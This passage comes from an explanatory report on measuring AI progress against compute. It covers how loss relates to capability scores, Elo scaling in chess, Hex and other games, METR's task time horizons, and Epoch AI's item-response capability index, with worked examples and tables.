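| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

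From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss indicates roughly the least it can do but not the most.

Ivanov used open-weight models to estimate roughly how much progress came without lower loss. He fitted each model's index score as a linear function of its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. About 52% of the progress therefore came without any improvement in loss (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The rest includes the effects of better pre-training algorithms and data as well as raw compute. If the best closed models follow a similar pattern, which Ivanov says is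 uncertain, raw pre-training compute probably accounts for less than half of their recent progress.

### Why the capability indices show no matching break

If OpenAI's base models began to improve several times faster in early 2026, one might expect its scores on capability indices to have risen faster too. Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a change in trend at that time.

On 5 December 2026, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a research note, which Techkoll summarises. A model's test scores depend partly on how well it predicts each token and partly on how effectively it uses many output tokens together, for example to work through a problem in steps. Loss measures only the first ability, and Pachocki also notes that step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower a model's loss. But models can use output tokens flexibly on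 both indices, so the indices reflect both abilities.

An index can then rise smoothly even when the sources of its gains change. Suppose that before 2026 OpenAI's models gained 2 points a year from better prediction and 14 from better use of tokens, and that afterwards they gained 12 and 4. The index would rise by 16 points a year throughout, but loss would suddenly start falling faster.

METR describes its notes as unfinished work with less review than its reports, and this one presents a hypothesis. The hypothesis requires gains from one source to slow at about the time gains from the other speed up. That would be less of a coincidence if OpenAI had moved researchers and chips from reinforcement learning back to pre-training, but the note doesn't establish that it did.

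### Evidence that would separate the causes

The most useful missing evidence is the plot Raschka asked for, which would show loss against training FLOP instead of release date. It should include small runs as well as finished models, so that each generation of algorithms has its own curve.

| Cause | What the plot would show |
|---|---|
| A delayed increase in compute | The 2026 models lie further along the old curve |
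| Better algorithms or data | The 2026 models lie below the old curve at the same FLOP |
| Algorithms that work better at scale | The gap below the old curve widens as FLOP increases |
| A tokenizer change or an unrepresentative sample | The gap shrinks when researchers measure loss per character on several kinds of fresh text |

Companies probably have much of this data already, since they use small runs to predict how large ones will perform. Davidson asks them to publish the results of training new algorithms at the previous year's scale, which would show how much of each gain depends on extra compute. McCandlish's disclosure is a small step in this direction. If most Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, bigger final runs can explain only so much of Anthropic's recent progress. The figures for individual models remain secret, however.

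Even a complete plot of capability against FLOP couldn't distinguish AI help from two years of human research, because both would shift the curve in the same way. To separate the two, researchers would need a record of when each improvement was found, how much of the work AI systems did, and how long the improvement took to reach a full-scale run. Kaplan has proposed that companies track how much AI speeds up their research, and that outside auditors embedded in the companies check the figures.

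## Reading Elo ratings against computing power

Games have a much longer record of returns to compute than language models do. They also allow cleaner experiments, because a researcher can give the same program more time per move and change nothing else. Most of these results are in Elo ratings, a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. If one player rates d points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

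E = 1/(1 + 10^(-d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. With a lead of 200 points, 10^(-0.5) is 0.316 and E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. Over 100 games, that could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. Only differences matter, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would change no prediction.

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) explains that Elo is the logarithm of playing strength. Fogelson and colleagues compare strength to the number of lottery tickets a player holds when a random draw picks the winner. A 400-point lead means holding ten times as many tickets as the opponent. If each tenfold increase in compute adds c points of Elo, strength grows as compute to the power c/400. The same results therefore show logarithmic returns to compute in Elo and power-law returns in strength.

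The Elo scale has no upper limit, because the formula always allows for another player 400 points higher, but skill at a particular game can have one. In a finite game with no luck or hidden information, such as chess, perfect play exists even if nobody knows what it is. When two players meet twice and swap sides, a perfect player is sure of at least half the points, so nobody can rate above it in head-to-head play.

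### Chess, Go and three practical fields

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared Elo ratings with computing power for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and Go programs since 1990. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points in chess and 246 in Go. Both gains mean that playing strength grows as about the 0.6 power of compute, so ten times the compute makes a program about four times as strong, enough to score 80% against the same program running on the original compute. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had planned on a gain of 200 points.

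Computing power explained 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go. But algorithms improved as compute grew, as they did with language models, so some of the effect attributed to compute in the regression came from better algorithms. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, ran the 2016 chess engine Stockfish 8 at the speeds of older machines. On a 1997 home computer, it would have matched Kasparov. Home programs of the time reached that level only around 2006, so better software had about the same effect as ten years of hardware improvements.

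Thompson and colleagues also fitted Elo as a power law of compute and found an exponent of 0.05. They contrasted this with exponents of 0.25 to 0.4 for physical capital in national economies. That comparison means little for games because the exponent depends on Elo's arbitrary zero point.

They also found roughly logarithmic returns in three practical fields. With each tenfold increase in computing power, the error in three-day temperature forecasts fell by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. The error was 3.0 degrees in 2017, so the trend would reach zero after nine more tenfold increases, though the chaos of the atmosphere should stop the improvement well before then. In protein folding, the same increase in computing power raised the match between predicted and real structures by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale, though this estimate comes from only five systems. In exploratory offshore drilling,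 it raised BP's success rate by 43 percentage points, after adjusting for the depletion of easy wells. At that rate, success would go from 0% to 100% in 2.3 orders of magnitude. The drilling result covers only BP because the data for three other companies were too sparse or too erratic to use.

### Elo per doubling of search

A chess engine looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and each position it examines is a node. The figure of 242 points per tenfold increase equals 73 per doubling, close to the 70 that chess programmers often quote. But a single engine does not gain at a steady rate as it gets more time. Hippke had Stockfish 8 play against itself with half the search, then halved it again, twelve times in all. Individual steps ranged from 335 points down to 14, with some noise, so the table averages them in groups of four.

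| Nodes per move | Rating | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,300 | 1,903 to 2,802 | 225 |
| 68,300 to 1.09 million | 2,802 to 3,205 | 101 |
| 1.09 million to 17.5 million | 3,205 to 3,302 | 24 |

Other estimates of the Elo gain from doubling computing power show a similar decline. *The New Chess World Champion*, written almost 18 years after Deep Blue's victory, reports that the usual estimate had dropped over ten years from 50 points per doubling to about 30. In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, Blass puts the gain for today's top engines at almost nothing.

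For an older engine, Houdini 3, Laskos, in *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, gives a rule of thumb for the gain from doubling a search of N nodes per move:

gain ≈ 18,100/(ln N)²

Under this rule, doubling the number of nodes adds about 95 Elo points at a million nodes and 42 at a billion. Gains that shrink this fast have a finite sum, which is about 26,100/ln N for an engine that starts at N nodes. An engine that starts at ten million nodes could therefore gain only about 1,600 points, however long it searched. Increasing its nodes by eleven orders of magnitude would add about 1,000 points, whereas a constant 70 points per doubling would add about 2,600. The total is very rough because the rule comes from a narrow range of searches, but it shows how a rating can rise with every doubling and still never pass a fixed limit.

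Kominek (2025), in *The future of computer chess*, ran similar doubling experiments on five versions of Stockfish and found S-shaped curves. At its steepest, the curve rose by 100 Elo points per doubling for version 1.31 and by 319 for version 16. Better software gained more from extra search when it had very little, but the curves still flattened near a limit of about 4,000 on his set of starting positions. Kominek attributes this to the short length of chess games. Once two engines make only about one mistake in 1,000 moves, most of their games contain no mistakes and end in draws. If games lasted a million moves, there would be room for more levels of skill above today's best.

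A program's rating curve can flatten while the program is still far from perfect play. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a small engine that had almost stopped improving with training, at a benchmark rating of about 2,340. Raising its search from 64 to 400 positions per move added roughly 310 to 380 points, so the plateau came from the engine's training and not from any limit of chess itself.

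### Hex, where perfect play is known

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Draws are impossible, and the game gets harder as the board gets larger. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself, guided by a search through future moves. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks at different stages of training and had them play about 700 million games. The Elo scale was set so that MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, had a rating of zero and weaker players had negative ratings.

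On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training compute started flat, at the level of random play. It then climbed by about 500 points per tenfold increase in compute and went flat again at zero. Hex has a ceiling because even a weak opponent will occasionally play a perfect game by luck. Since Hex has no draws, this ceiling contradicts Fogelson and colleagues' suggestion that strength might grow without limit against a fixed opponent in a game without draws.

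Jones notes that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time, and compares this to a toy game. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. Every number is equally likely to be the highest, so a player with *a* numbers beats one with *b* numbers with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). Ten times the compute gives odds of ten to one, or exactly 400 Elo points. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this slope of 400 points per tenfold increase in compute as a reference for language-model agents, since it is what they would gain from independent attempts alone. The measured slope in Hex is somewhat better, at 500, which implies that a player with twice the compute wins 70% of the time.

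Each extra row on the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Jones's fitted line gives about 2 × 10^16 FLOP for a 9×9 board. If the pattern held far beyond the boards in the experiment, 10^27 FLOP would be enough for a board with about 21 rows. The +3, +11 and +20 marks (10^30, 10^38 and 10^47 FLOP) would be enough for about 25, 34 and 45 rows. Each board size has its own ceiling, so moving to a larger board makes it possible to use more compute, but twenty orders of magnitude add only about 24 rows.

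Jones also varied the amount of search during play. Ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much search, until the search had shrunk to a single position. An agent that examined 150 positions per move could therefore play equally well with ten after tenfold more training. Given the 500-point slope for training, this implies about 425 Elo points per tenfold increase in search. A tenfold increase in search thus adds fewer points than one in training, but search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them.

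### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros repeated this kind of experiment with AlphaZero agents, training 1,326 in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players rotate a quarter of the board after each turn. In both games, playing strength grew as compute to the power 0.55, or 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. Jones's results give an exponent of about 1.3 under the same formula. Neumann and Gros don't know why the exponents differ, but suggest that the games or the shape of the networks might be responsible. Forecasters therefore can't assume that a slope measured in one game will hold in another.

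Neumann and Gros also found that a network's loss on positions from a game solver poorly predicted how its playing strength would scale.

In Connect Four, Elo ratings rose in a straight line as networks grew, until the agents were within about ten points of a perfect solver. Results from smaller networks did not indicate that a ceiling was near. A long straight line in Elo is therefore weak evidence that a ceiling is far away.

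### Draws compress ratings

The *Stockfish FAQ* gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is clearly better but scores only 58.5%, a lead of 60 Elo points. Without the draws, the same wins and losses would give a lead of 391 points.

According to *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026), about 95% of games between top engines are draws. At that rate, an engine that won every decisive game would lead by just 17 Elo points. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) found a similar problem in correspondence chess, where players may consult engines. Draws became more common as players got stronger, and Elo ratings hardly reflected the differences between them.

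Engine testers get around this by starting games from positions that favour one side and playing each position twice with the sides swapped. In the Stockfish project's *Useful data*, Stockfish 17 leads Stockfish 14 by 164 points from unbalanced openings but by only 72 from balanced ones, at the same speed of play. A different formula that compares won and lost pairs of games and leaves out drawn pairs gives leads of 221 and 205, so the choice of openings affects the result much less.

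Another solution is to measure the gap between engines in compute. Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in very fast games, and about 16 times as long in slower ones. These ratios don't depend on the definition of Elo. By this measure, the newer engine's advantage grows with search time, while the rating gap from unbalanced openings stays nearly constant.

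### The pool of opponents

Ratings from different groups of players are not directly comparable. Thompson and colleagues compare Stockfish's rating of 3,547 with the 2,882 of Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human ever. The Elo formula predicts that Carlsen would score about 2% against Stockfish. But Stockfish's rating comes from games against other engines, and according to the FAQ, rating it on the human scale would require a person to play it long enough to get at least a few draws and wins. The chess regression has a similar weakness, since it uses games against people up to 2006 and games between computers after that.

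Using a single rating also assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C. Jones gives rock-paper-scissors as a case where this fails completely and ratings carry no information. Milder failures can affect real games. In a pool of weak players, an engine that sets traps may score better, and so rate higher, than a perfect player that settles for draws. Hippke's figures come from one engine playing against itself, and the rating gaps might be smaller against other engines.

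*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) uses Elo for single-player tasks. It simulates a match between two agents from their results and gives a randomly acting agent a rating of zero. The best average reward may not rise smoothly with compute, so the study fits a straight line to Elo instead. The ratings depend on which agents are included.

### Taste in chatbot ratings

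Some chatbot leaderboards use similar ratings. A user sees two answers to the same question and votes for the one they prefer, and the operator fits ratings to the votes. The votes depend on tone, length and layout as well as on whether an answer is right.

For example, suppose two chatbots answer 80% of questions equally well, and users prefer the first one's style 60% of the time. On the other 20%, only the second is right, and it wins 90% of the votes. The second chatbot's overall score is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5, so the two have equal ratings even though the second is right much more often. More compute could widen the gap in accuracy without changing the ratings much, if most users ask questions that both chatbots can already answer.

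### What another 400 points means

By definition, a 400-point Elo lead gives a player ten-to-one odds. Gaining 400 points improves a player's results against a fixed opponent by an amount that depends on the player's starting rating.

| Lead over the opponent | Expected score | Expected score after gaining 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| −400 | 9.1% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 90.9% |
| 400 | 90.9% | 99.0% |
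| 800 | 99.0% | 99.9% |

Someone who only wants to beat the world champion would value the second gain highly and the fourth almost not at all. But the fourth could still decide a match against a rival engine that is also improving.

The increase in search needed to gain 400 Elo points also varies with an engine's strength. In Hippke's experiment, Stockfish 8 gained its first 400 points by multiplying its search by about 2.5. The last 400, from roughly 2,900 to 3,300, required multiplying it by about 170.

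A chess engine close to perfect play may have no room to gain another 400 points. If Thompson and colleagues' line for chess continued from 3,547, ratings would reach about 4,270 after 3 more orders of magnitude of compute, 6,210 after 11 and 8,390 after 20. Kominek puts the ceiling near 4,000 on his test positions, and thinks 4,500 may be reasonable with openings that favour one side. The line passes 4,000 after about two orders of magnitude and 4,500 after about four. After 11, it implies that an engine would be favoured by more than 10,000 to one over a perfect player, even though a perfect player can always get at least half the points.

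## Reading task time horizons

Most work has no opponent, so Elo ratings can't measure how well a model does it. For tasks such as programming, METR instead compares AI models with skilled people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. It indicates how difficult a task the model can complete, not how long the model runs. When AI agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

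### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, nearly all in software. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. A long task has to be one connected piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

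METR first times paid professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, as they attempt the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one slow person affects less than the ordinary average. If three engineers take 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 70. If a task has no valid times, an expert estimates its length.

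The AI model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t = h. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

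horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose a model passes 80% of its attempts at one-hour tasks and 20% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4 to 1/4, a factor of 16, while task length rises by the same factor, so β is 1 and the odds are h/t.

| Time the task takes people | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
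| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 64 hours | 1 to 16 | 6% |

The model's 50% horizon is four hours, and its 80% horizon is one hour.

GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it passed every attempt at about a third and failed every attempt at another third, so a 50% chance of success doesn't mean that a second attempt will probably succeed after a failure.

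### The trend

Kwa and colleagues, whose work METR first published in March 2025, report that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew 3.3-fold a year. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 reached 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues suspected that growth had sped up since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have horizons of up to 27 hours.

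In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). November's figure of 27 hours is close to the forecast, although it comes from different tasks.

A working month is 167 hours. The number of doublings from 27 hours is

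log₂(167/27) = 2.6

At 3.6 months each, these doublings would take about nine and a half months, until September 2027. At the older rate of seven months, they would take until mid-2028. Both dates are extrapolations that hold only if the trend continues on tasks longer than any METR has used to establish it. An error in today's horizon matters less than an error in the rate. If today's horizon were actually 2.3 times shorter, the newer trend would reach a one-month horizon only four months later.

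### Infinite horizons

The time-horizon scale has no upper limit, but it can still stop working at a finite level of ability. Suppose a system notices and repairs its mistakes as fast as it makes them. It would then be no more likely to fail on a year-long project than on a month-long one. If its success rate levelled off at 60% for long tasks, it would never fall to 50%, so the system's 50% horizon would be infinite, though its 80% horizon would still be finite.

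An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so horizons would have to grow faster than exponentially for a system to reach an infinite horizon. For example, if the next doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would take 3.6/(1 − 0.9) = 36 months, and the horizon would become infinite in November 2029. This example only illustrates how sharply the curve could bend.

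There is little evidence for such a bend. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The doubling time has since halved, but a single change to a faster steady rate would explain that as well as continuing acceleration would.

A system could also have an infinite horizon and still be limited in ability. For example, one system might succeed on 60% of long projects and another on 90%, yet both could have infinite horizons. A forecaster would then need another scale to compare them.

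### The gap between 50% and 80%

In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons and doubled at almost the same rate. The gap has since widened. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 were 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%, a factor of ten.

Part of this seems to come from the fitted curve. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The formula predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one.

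Users often need more than 80% reliability, especially when they can't easily check the work. In the worked example, the 99% horizon would be about two and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish horizons at 99%, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### Too few long tasks

Only 14 of the original 170 tasks took people eight hours or longer. METR (2026) raised that to 31 of 228 in January, but none took over 30 hours, and METR warned that the expanded suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. Longer tasks are expensive to add, since timing two people on each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, even if everyone succeeded.

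Many of the human times are also guesses. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks had no valid measured time. METR estimates that four in five expert guesses are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest listed times are probably overestimates on average, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%.

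Including failed human attempts has the opposite effect. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that it raised horizons by 28–47%. None of the variations in that analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%, since an error that affects all models equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The slope could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, because their times would be too short and the growth in horizons would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

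Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI depends on its length, whereas METR's formula assumes that each doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that difficulty hardly changed between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. They see no reason to expect the roughly straight relationship on either side of this flat stretch to continue beyond 30 hours. Part of any future speed-up or slowdown in the growth of horizons could therefore come from the tasks rather than the models.

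### Mostly software

METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Time horizons may be of little use in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study by Mertens and colleagues, in which the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of workplace tasks.

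The people METR times are also new to the project. On a small set of repairs to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's regular maintainers. If that ratio held more widely, a task that takes a contractor 27 hours would take a maintainer about 1.5 to 5.4 hours.

The scale is meant to leave out much of what makes a task difficult for people. In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan pointed out that someone who can solve a simple differential equation may take no longer than someone multiplying two-digit numbers by hand. David Rein, one of Kwa's co-authors, replied that METR wants to factor out expertise and get closer to the number of actions a task requires. Models had already solved olympiad problems that few people can solve, but they still failed at ordinary errands.

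Models also do worse on messier tasks, such as those without clear feedback, than on tidy ones of the same length. Kwa and colleagues found that performance improved at a similar rate on both, which is some reassurance about the trend. METR's November update added tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

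Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work are far shorter than those extrapolated from benchmarks. For the same models, the extrapolated 80% horizons are 33 times as long as those on work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those on work inside Google. The extrapolated horizons are weak evidence, because Naam converts them from scores on Epoch AI's index instead of using METR's measurements.

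Naam also lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison, and they would lower 80% horizons more than 50% horizons. Suppose that 15% of real requests are impossible and that the model in the worked example handles the rest as before. To succeed on 80% of all requests, it must succeed on 94% of the possible ones, so its 80% horizon drops from an hour to 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon drops only from four hours to 2.8. Impossible requests at this rate would explain a fourfold gap but not a 33-fold one. Unless far more requests are impossible, real work is probably much harder for AI than benchmark tasks of the same length.

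### Why horizons grow exponentially

If training compute grew fivefold a year in both periods, horizons grew as about the 0.7 power of compute in the first period and about the 1.4 power in the second. Raw compute alone is unlikely to explain this change. The main explanations differ on what else changed, and therefore on the effect of adding compute.

Reinforcement learning, which companies began to use much more around 2024, is the most obvious candidate to explain the acceleration. Epoch AI found that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. Compute for reinforcement learning can also grow very fast for a while because it starts from a small base. If a company raised reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its training compute over two years while total compute grew 25-fold, compute for reinforcement learning would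 grow 1,250-fold. If horizons depended only on reinforcement learning compute, a plot of horizons against total compute would be about 2.2 times as steep during those two years as after the share stopped rising.

On this view, the recent slope overstates the long-run returns to compute, and growth in horizons should slow to something like the older trend. Some forecasters expected the slowdown to start in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time in November 2026 was 3.6 months, which shows no sign of a slowdown yet, though AI help with research or more inference spending per task could be hiding it.

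Another explanation is that developers keep fixing the most common kinds of failure. Suppose each kind is 10% rarer than the one before it, and the horizon is inversely proportional to the total rate of remaining failures. Fixing the seven most common kinds leaves 0.9^7, or 48%, of that total, so the horizon roughly doubles, and fixing seven more doubles it again. A steady pace of repairs therefore produces exponential growth, and faster repairs shorten the doubling time. If the frequency of failures instead fell as a power of their rank, the same pace of repairs would make horizons grow as a power of time, and each doubling would take longer than the last.

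In Kwa and colleagues' sample of failed runs, repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by o1. Giving up too early rose from 8 failures to 16, making it o1's main fault. The samples are small, and o1's failures were on harder tasks.

In this account, compute matters only insofar as it helps developers find and fix failures. If every tenfold increase in compute removed the same number of kinds of failure, the horizon would follow a power law in compute. If researchers' time were the bottleneck, more compute would do little until AI systems could take over fixing failures.

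Training data may also explain why time horizons grow exponentially. Longer tasks involve more separate demands, and a model is likely to fail at any demand unlike those in its training. If the share of unfamiliar demands falls as a power of the amount of relevant data, and developers increase that data exponentially, horizons will grow exponentially too. Compute can produce more practice data in programming, where a program can generate exercises and check the answers, but it can't easily do so for choosing a research direction, where the result may take years to judge. Returns to compute would then be high in software and much lower in fields where companies have to collect examples from people.

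METR found similar trends in other fields, which is some evidence against a sharp divide, unless relevant data grew just as fast in those fields. The three explanations are compatible, since reinforcement learning creates practice data and removes common failures. Their predictions differ most for a case where compute keeps growing but research effort and human data do not. If the recent speed-up came from the rising share of reinforcement learning, horizons would then grow more slowly. If progress depended mostly on researchers fixing failures, horizons would barely grow. If relevant data mattered most, they would grow mainly on tasks that a computer can check.

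## Reading item-response ability scores

Time horizons depend on how long people take to complete tasks, which is expensive to measure for long tasks and impossible for tasks nobody can do. Item-response theory, a method from educational testing, doesn't need these times. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty together, from the pattern of successes and failures.

In the usual version, the chance of success p follows the same logistic equation as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. With θ for an AI model's ability, D for the item's difficulty and α for the slope of the item's curve, rearranging that equation gives

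ln(p / (1 − p)) = α(θ − D)

The left side, the log-odds of success, is zero when ability equals difficulty, which makes p 50%.

### Comparing models that never took the same test

Suppose an old model has taken only an easy benchmark, A, and a new model has taken only a hard one, C. Two other models connect them through a third benchmark, B. All slopes are 1, and A has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Score on A | Score on B | Score on C |
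|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | – | – |
| Link 1 | 88% | 50% | – |
| Link 2 | – | 73% | 27% |
| New | – | – | 50% |

Link 1 has log-odds of 2 on A, so its ability is 2. It scores 50% on B, so B's difficulty is also 2. Link 2 has log-odds of 1 on B and −1 on C, so its ability is 3 and C's difficulty is 4. The old model's ability is therefore 1 and the new model's is 4. The equation predicts that the old model would score 27% on B and the new model 88%.

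The size of the new model's lead depends on the slopes. If C's slope were ½, Link 2's score would put C's difficulty at 5, and the lead would be four units instead of three. A single model's score can't determine both a benchmark's slope and its difficulty, so a real index needs scores from several models on each benchmark. The Stanford AIMS Lab points out that the pattern of missing scores is also informative, because newer models tend to be more capable. Because of these gaps, comparisons between distant generations rely on chains of links, and errors can build up along them.

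### How Epoch AI builds its index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applied this item-response model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It treats each benchmark's average score as one item, because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

Predicted scores stay the same if you add the same number to every ability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes, so the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. The paper gives WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The public Epoch Capabilities Index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One of the paper's units equals about 24 points on that index.

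Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more index points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35.

These scores come from Epoch AI's data of September 2026:

| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
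|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The two fixed models have no interval because the other models' intervals describe their positions relative to these two. Epoch AI now fits the index with Bayesian statistics. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

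These intervals don't account for differences between versions of the index. Claude Fable 5 scores seven points higher on Anthropic's internal version, which uses Claude models in their best configurations. The best models gain about 14 points a year, so the difference equals about half a year of progress.

### Ability against the logarithm of compute

The best evidence on compute comes from families of models that share a training recipe, because better algorithms can't explain differences within a family. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and fitted

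ability = k ln(FLOP) + b

The three values of k were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, averaging 0.168. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds 0.168 × ln 10 = 0.39 units, or about 9 index points, with a range of 7 to 11. A single line fitted to all models with known compute gives 12 points, but that figure partly reflects better algorithms.

| Added raw compute, in orders of magnitude | Index points gained | As a multiple of the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 |
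|---|---|---|
| +3 | 28 (20–33) | 0.8 |
| +11 | 101 (72–121) | 2.8 |
| +20 | 184 (132–219) | 5.1 |

The ranges reflect only the spread between the three families. They assume the line stays straight, and there is little evidence for this. In Epoch AI's September data, the Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters score 115.4, 125.5 and 129.0. Meta trained all three on about the same amount of text, so compute rose roughly in proportion to size. The score rises by about 11 points per tenfold increase in compute between the 8 and 70 billion models, and by under 5 between the 70 and 405 billion models. The drop could reflect diminishing returns on the index itself or just noise, since the smallest model's interval is 17 points wide. The family spans only 1.7 orders of magnitude in compute.

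### Whether progress sped up

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration on four metrics. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, from a straight line to a hyperbola. It then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, added another data point and repeated the process.

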